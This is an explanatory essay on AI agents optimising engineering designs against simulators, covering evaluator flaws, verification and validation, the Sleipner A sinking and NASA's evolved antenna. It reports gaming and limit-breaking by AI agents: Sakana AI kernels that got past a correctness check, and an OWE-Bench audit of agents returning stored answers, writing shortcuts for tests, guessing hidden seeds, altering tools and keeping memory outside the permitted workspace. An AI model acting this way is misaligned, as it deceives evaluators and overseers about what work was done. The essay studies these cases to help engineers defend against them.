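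An agent that finds a flaw can also report it, as Google's coding agent did with the floating panels. Before releasing OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues used agents to find weaknesses in its tasks. They told the agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the evaluator's source code.

### Sakana AI's faster programs

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. An evaluator compared each kernel's output with a reference and measured its running time. Sakana AI reported that its kernels were often 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside users soon tested some of the kernels, and one found that a kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

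Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check. The company reported other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised, tightened the evaluation and said it would revise its paper and results.

Sakana AI described this as cheating, but the correction does not establish whether the language model recognised the flaw. A search that keeps the fastest kernels would also keep one that passed the check by accident. The case shows that the evaluator could be exploited, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model cheated knowingly.

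Comparing a kernel's measured time with a physical limit can expose some errors of this kind. If a kernel must read one gigabyte from memory that delivers 2000 gigabytes per second, it needs at least half a millisecond. A much shorter measured time means the kernel skipped work or the measurement is wrong. This check misses false speed-ups that stay within the limit. Cole and colleagues use similar hardware limits to estimate the best achievable scores for their kernel tasks.

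### An audit of 2912 attempts

Cole and colleagues checked every run behind OWE-Bench's main results for knowing exploitation and tampering. They counted a run as an *exploit attempt* if the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering, for example by altering the evaluation code, recovering hidden answers or exploiting gaps between the task and its checks. An attempt counted even if it failed or the agent later undid it. The agent didn't have to state its intention, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. The researchers recorded ambiguous cases and false claims of success separately.

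Language models read all 2912 runs, then the researchers checked each finding by hand against the commands, the instructions and the grader. They counted 38 attempts to cheat, or 1.3% of runs, and left out eleven borderline cases. The manual check guards against false positives, but it would not find attempts the language models missed.

The most common attempt to cheat was in a CAD task that asked for a program to convert unfamiliar drawings into parts. In ten runs, the agents' programs instead returned stored copies or pieces of the public example parts. In seven runs of another task, Gemini 4 Argon wrote shortcuts for the public test functions, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Beam 1.0 disguised unchanged starter code in four runs, which all scored zero. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds behind them, but failed. No attempt to tamper with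 the grader raised a score. Inkling altered a tool that collected its changes, but this had no effect because the grader used its own copy of the checking code.

Eight of the 38 attempts had earned some reward, and the researchers changed those scores to zero:

| Model | What the agent did | Scores changed to zero | Fall in the model's average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Reused stored example parts | 2 | 0.13 |
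| GLM-5.3 | Kept working memory outside the permitted workspace | 1 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Kept working memory outside the permitted workspace | 1 | 0.03 |
| Kimi K3.1 | Reused stored example parts | 3 | 0.01 |
| Inkling | Reused stored example parts | 1 | 0.00 |

No model's rank changed. Three of the six results with stored parts were already worth zero on the leaderboard's scale, because such a copy earns the task's starting score. The researchers could not tell how much the extra memory had contributed to the score in the two workspace violations.

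### Are more capable agents more likely to cheat?

In this audit, the most capable agents rarely attempted exploits. According to the published counts, the seven highest-ranked models together made at most three attempts in 1456 runs. Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks eighth of fourteen, had the highest rate at 5.3%, followed by the two lowest-ranked models, Inkling at 4.8% and Beam at 4.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks tenth and made no attempts, so low ability doesn't explain the pattern.

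The audit can't show how agents would behave with a weaker evaluator, because the researchers had already removed flaws they found in testing and the agents could not see the final grader. A capable agent might also exploit a gap in a way that looks like ordinary engineering. Cole and colleagues caution that finding no attempts to cheat does not prove there were none.

More importantly, the audit leaves out cases where an agent benefits from a simulator's errors without knowing it, and skill may matter more there. A better agent can search a simulator's range of designs more thoroughly without intending to exploit it. In an accelerator design task in Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 at first only matched the standard design. When it had the simulator's source code, it wrote a program to try many configurations and found one that scored 18.75 times as well within the area and accuracy limits.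 This was legitimate use of the simulator, and the gain may be real. But the same search would also find a configuration whose performance the simulator greatly overestimates, and the score alone would not show whether the gain was real.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the second claim. Capable agents can search more effectively, so they are more likely to find a flaw, but OWE-Bench does not show that they are more willing to cheat.

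### What Frontier-Eng's safeguards protect

*Frontier-Eng* uses several safeguards against reward hacking. Its evaluators and reference data are read-only, so an agent cannot loosen a limit or change the scoring formula. Each candidate runs in a separate temporary folder that contains only files the agent may use, which keeps hidden answers out of reach. The benchmark reads the score from the evaluator's output, so a candidate cannot write a high score into a file. Where it suits the task, the evaluator also varies random seeds, inputs or scenarios, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising one test.

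These measures address most of the tampering found in OWE-Bench's audit, if the isolation is secure. They ensure that the recorded score is the one the evaluator calculated, but they don't reduce the evaluator's own error.

In the battery-charging task, for example, suppose the simplified simulator calculates one temperature for the whole cell, although the middle of a real cell gets hotter than its surface. A charging profile might reach 44 °C in the simulation, below a limit of 45 °C, while the middle of the real cell reaches 50 °C. The profile would overheat the battery but still pass every safeguard, because the agent has not edited the simulator or read any hidden file, and the score comes from the simulator's own output.

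Testing the profile from different starting temperatures may not help, because every test uses the same model. If each test has a constant error of 5 and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10, averaging a hundred tests reduces that standard deviation to 1 but leaves the constant error at 5. Varied tests can expose a flaw that appears only under some conditions, but not one that affects every test equally.

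The same problem arises in the *Frontier-Eng* task of placing pressure sensors on a car, where the evaluator includes a neural network with frozen weights. Freezing the weights stops an agent from changing them, but also preserves every error the network has learned.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their benchmark. Isolation prevents agents from changing the official evaluator, but an agent can still exploit a mismatch between the score and the purpose of the design. The researchers rely on logs of each run to detect this. The logs can show a suspicious command or a false description, but neither will appear if the agent doesn't know that its design benefits from the mismatch.

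## Checking a winning design before it is built

Secure evaluators and logs do not always reveal simulator errors, so engineers also need to check the winning design before building it, against evidence that the search did not use.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that the computer has solved the equations correctly. *Validation* means checking that the equations describe the real object well enough for the intended use. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives general guidance on both in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which it reaffirmed in 2025. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has 43 requirements for models that support decisions about spacecraft and other systems. NASA wrote the original version partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle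 Columbia.

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a short course for engineering students, divides verification into two parts. In *code verification*, engineers run the program on a problem with a known answer and check that the error shrinks at the expected rate as the mesh elements get smaller. In *solution verification*, they solve the actual design, whose exact answer is unknown, on several meshes to estimate the error.

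Suppose the highest calculated stress in a bracket is 180 MPa with 4 mm elements, 192 MPa with 2 mm elements and 195 MPa with 1 mm elements. The first increase is 12 MPa and the second is 3 MPa, a quarter as large. If this pattern continues, the remaining increases add up to 1 MPa, so the exact solution is about 196 MPa and the result from the finest mesh is only 0.5% too low. At a perfectly sharp inside corner, the stress would rise without limit as the mesh was refined, because the equations give an infinite value there.

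Even an exact solution can be very inaccurate if the model puts the load in the wrong place. Validation therefore compares the model with measurements, which must not be the ones engineers used to tune it. NASA also accepts comparison with a similar system or a more detailed simulation. The full-deployment check on the stent used a more detailed simulation, so it could not reveal an effect that both simulations left out.

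### Why validation does not carry over to an unusual design

NASA defines validation relative to a model's intended uses, so a model valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. In ASME's example, engineers who want a traffic model to predict rush hours should test it with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday.

The *validation domain* is the range of conditions that the tests cover. A prediction inside it is an interpolation, and one outside it is an extrapolation.

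Suppose a team tests the bending formula for the aluminium cantilever on bars 30 to 60 mm deep and 10 to 15 mm thick, and every prediction is within 2% of the measurement. This validates the formula for bars in that range. Suppose a search then returns the bar 100 mm deep and 3 mm thick. Its main weakness is buckling, and the tests give no information about that because every tested bar was too thick to buckle.

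Designs with many dimensions can easily fall outside the validation domain. If the tests cover 80% of the range of each of 20 independent dimensions, they cover only about 1% of the possible combinations (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). An optimiser also tends to push dimensions to their limits, where tests are often scarce. A design can also differ from the tested ones in a way that no list of dimensions shows. For example, if none of the tested mechanisms had a hinge at a single point, the tests cannot validate a model of one that does, even if its length and thickness are ordinary.

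Equations based on well-understood physics often hold far beyond the tested range, and engineers often have to extrapolate to make new products. The main risk is that the new design could behave or fail in a way that the tested ones could not. If that is possible, engineers can build and test a small sample with the unusual feature before they rely on the model.

### A sequence of checks

The table lists six checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

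| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the design and remesh it | Gains that depend on one particular mesh | Wrong equations, loads or material data |
| Use a second solver | Programming errors, unsuitable elements, mistakes in the set-up | Physics that both solvers leave out |
| Simulate at higher fidelity | Harmful simplifications in the search's simulator | Effects that the detailed model also leaves out |
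| Test conditions outside the search | Designs tuned to the tested conditions | Conditions that nobody thinks of |
| Ask manufacturing and maintenance staff | Features that are hard to make, inspect, assemble or repair | Problems outside the reviewers' experience |
| Build and test a prototype | Missing physics and unexpected manufacturing defects | Slow wear, variation between parts, untested conditions |

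A second solver is most useful if another engineer builds its model from the drawings, because importing the first model's file would also import any mistakes in its loads or supports. A hand calculation can also serve as a second check, and is often the quickest way to find a large error.

It helps to simulate both the winner and the original design at higher fidelity. Some errors affect both results equally and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference can be more reliable than either result alone.

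The design should also be checked under conditions the search didn't cover, including small manufacturing errors. NASA calls a result *robust* if slight changes in the inputs don't change it meaningfully. The cantilever that barely met both the stress and buckling limits is not robust, because if it is made 5% too thin, it buckles at about 860 N instead of 1000 N.

A prototype test should measure the quantities the simulation predicted, such as strain, as well as whether the part survived. If a bracket carries its load but strains twice as much as predicted, the simulation was wrong even though the part passed. Testing one prototype also reveals little about rare defects. If 5% of parts would fail, a single test part has a 95% chance of passing, and it takes 59 test parts to bring the chance that they all pass below 5%.

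### Keeping the checker out of the search

A check loses some of its value each time it influences which design wins. Suppose a detailed simulation wrongly approves 5% of bad designs. If the search keeps producing unrelated bad designs and engineers submit them until one passes, there is a 64% chance that one will pass within twenty attempts.

The risk is greater if the search uses the check's results to choose later designs. The check then becomes part of the evaluator, and the search can move towards designs that pass because of the check's errors. The same applies to the held-out models that drug researchers used to test their surrogates.

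Engineers should still act on the results of a check. When the solar-panel designs failed inspection, it was sensible to patch the simulator and search again. But passing the patched test is weaker evidence than passing a test that the search has never influenced, so the next winner needs a fresh check. Engineers can use the cheaper checks to guide revisions, record how often each one has led to a revision, and reserve at least one, usually the prototype test, for the final candidate.

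Independence also depends on the people and tools involved. A reviewer who starts from the designer's assumptions is likely to repeat the designer's mistakes. A language model reviewing its own design has the same weakness, even in a new session, because its training is the same.

### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base had 24 cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger in a controlled test when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. Oil & Gas Journal's *Substructure Sinking May Delay Sleipner Gas* (1991) values the lost structure at 1.3 billion kroner, or 194 million dollars.

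The wall separated a shaft from a *tricell*, a triangular space between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open to the sea, so the water in them pressed harder on the walls as the base went deeper.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports the findings of the platform's owner, the Norwegian state oil company Statoil. The engineers had divided the base into 23,000 finite elements. In the area that failed, the calculated shear forces, which push one section of a wall sideways past the next, were 53% of the correct values. If the engineers had designed the wall with a safety factor of 1.5 against the calculated shear, its real factor would have been 1.5 × 0.53, or about 0.8, too low for the wall to survive.

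Statoil found two further errors. The steel reinforcement in the corners was badly detailed, and the engineers had given the joints between walls the same shear reinforcement as the walls themselves. Statoil concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the correct forces, because the joints needed their own detailed analysis. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the tricell could have resisted about 20 metres more water if certain bars had been half a metre longer, or if the stirrups, steel loops that resist shear, had continued higher up the wall.

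Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, traces how the analysis went wrong. The engineers were trying to make the base lighter than earlier ones, and the tricell walls proved too long for their reduced thickness. Instead of thickening the walls, the team shortened them by filling in the sharp corners of the tricells. This reduced the number of elements across each wall in the finite-element model from six to four, which the team thought would not affect accuracy. Some elements were also skewed by 13° or 26°, but the software handbook described results as generally good up to 45°.

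An outside reviewer, Veritec, raised concerns about long, narrow elements. In response, the team reviewed the irregular elements and corrected some, but did not correct those in the tricells. Veritec's contract covered only the documents that Statoil selected, not the whole analysis.

Wackers argues that there was "no error" at the time, because every decision met the accepted standards and passed its reviews. This convincingly explains why capable engineers did not notice the problem, but the calculated forces were still wrong. The explanation also strengthens the case for checks that don't depend on the designers' judgement. Statoil's investigators noted that the project relied on the analysis with few independent evaluations of its results.

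A rough calculation needs no finite elements. At a depth of 65 metres, seawater exerts a pressure of about 0.65 MPa. If a wall spans 4 metres between equal supports, each support must carry half the load, or

0.65 MPa × 4 m ÷ 2 = 1.3 MN per metre of height.

A finite-element result of about half that value would be a clear warning. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on the accident, notes that engineers can often tell from experience where the critical sections will be.

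The investigators later applied several of the checks in the table. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that advised Statoil, repeated the calculations with other software and found much higher forces. According to a web page that quotes SINTEF's conclusions, a more careful analysis predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the 65 metres at which the wall actually failed. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the causes. Norwegian Contractors could have tested such a section before building the base. One lesson Ivar Holand (1997) of SINTEF lists is that commercial software should automatically warn users about the risk of such errors.

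### How optimisation uses up safety margins

Safety factors allow for uncertainty. Engineers have set many of them by experience, keeping values with which few structures failed. But those structures usually had additional reserves, such as thicker walls than the calculation required.

Suppose a design code requires a safety factor of 1.5, traditional designs are typically 30% stronger than the code requires, and an effect that nobody models reduces the strength of some parts by 40%. An affected part of traditional design still has a real safety factor of 1.5 × 1.3 × 0.6 = 1.17, so it survives. If an optimiser removes the extra 30% of strength to save weight, the real factor falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the part fails, although it meets the same code.

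Several decisions left Sleipner A with less protection against errors in the calculated forces. The rules allowed lower safety coefficients under certain conditions, which Wackers attributes to the industry's trust in finite-element analysis. Earlier platforms of this type had valves to control the water pressure in the tricells, but Sleipner's tricells had open holes. The engineers also rejected a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, partly because the analysis showed that some of it was unnecessary. Each decision looked reasonable if the calculated forces were right.

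Optimisation can also bring many parts of a structure to their limits at once. If only one place is critical and it has a 1% chance of failing, the whole structure has a 1% chance of failing. With 60 such places that fail independently, the chance rises to 45%. In practice the failures are often related, which lowers the chance, but a structure with one weak place is still usually safer than one with 60.

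A safety factor protects only against errors in the quantities it covers. In the cantilever problem with a minimum thickness of 3 mm, a factor of 1.5 on stress reduces the permitted stress from 200 to 133 MPa. The lightest bar is then 122 mm deep instead of 100 mm, but its buckling load rises only from 77 N to 94 N, which is still less than a tenth of the actual load.

Engineers can require a separate safety margin for each known way the design could fail, so that the search cannot reduce those margins to improve the score. For failures that nobody has identified, they can raise the overall safety factor or limit how far the design departs from proven ones. Both measures add weight or cost, which can cancel much of the gain from optimisation. A lower safety factor is reasonable when tests on similar designs have reduced the uncertainty, but a more detailed simulation alone is a weaker reason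 to lower it.

### An antenna that passed its tests and flew

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission shows that a search can produce an unusual design that works. Researchers used two evolutionary algorithms to design radio antennas for the mission's three small satellites, which launched on 22 March 2006. One algorithm described an antenna as a branching set of construction steps, and the other as a list of numbers. The program took about ten hours to produce the initial design, according to SpaceNews.

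The researchers built and measured the best antenna from each algorithm. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the antenna that the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand. The comparison is useful because the contractor was working on the same problem. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) report that laboratory results for evolved antennas agreed well with the simulations.

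Neither of those antennas flew. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2005) explain in *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* that a change of launch vehicle put the satellites into a much lower orbit, which changed what the antennas had to do. By then the first designs were in flight-qualification testing. The researchers adjusted the algorithms, mostly how they scored designs, and ran them again. Within a month they had designed, prototyped and tested two new antennas. The mission approved one of these designs, and flight-qualified copies were launched. Tech Briefs describes them as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

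The first antennas performed well when measured, but the measurements validated them only for the original requirements, which were for the wrong orbit. Because the design loop was automatic, the researchers could correct this quickly by changing the score and reusing most of the program.

Antennas suit this approach well because the equations for radio waves are well established, a prototype is small enough to build quickly, and engineers can measure its main function directly in a laboratory. Hornby, Globus and colleagues expect similar success in other fields, but only where simulators are fast, accurate and capable enough. With a platform the size of Sleipner A, engineers can test sections but cannot build a full prototype for each revision.

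### Who is responsible for the design

The engineer or manufacturer normally remains responsible for a design generated with AI. In the United States, state laws generally require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for public structures. The engineer must have done the work or supervised it closely. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the plans for a car bracket may not have a seal. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a machine must assemble a technical file, including a risk assessment and the relevant calculations and test results, and sign a declaration that the machine meets the safety requirements.

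NASA's standard makes project managers responsible for naming the people who must meet each requirement and account for any they do not meet. The standard applies to models and simulations in general, whether a person or a program proposed the design. A NASA handbook (2026) gives further guidance on complying with it.

How much evidence a simulation needs usually depends on what could go wrong. For medical devices, the VVUQ 40 standard, listed by ASME (2026), calls for stronger evidence if a decision relies heavily on the model or if a wrong decision would have serious consequences. A simulation that only helps choose which stents to test in the laboratory would therefore need less evidence than one that replaces a laboratory test.

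None of the eleven documents in ASME's 2026 list is specifically about AI-generated designs. The list covers only ASME's modelling standards, so other professional bodies or regulators may have issued rules for such designs. The general standards still apply to the simulations behind an AI-generated design, but it is less clear what close supervision means when an agent has tried thousands of candidates without a person looking at them.

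An engineer who signs off on such a design needs a record of the search as well as the usual calculations and test results. The record should include the score, the stated constraints, the number of candidates and every change to the evaluator. It should also identify which checks influenced the search, because those checks are weaker evidence that the final design is safe.
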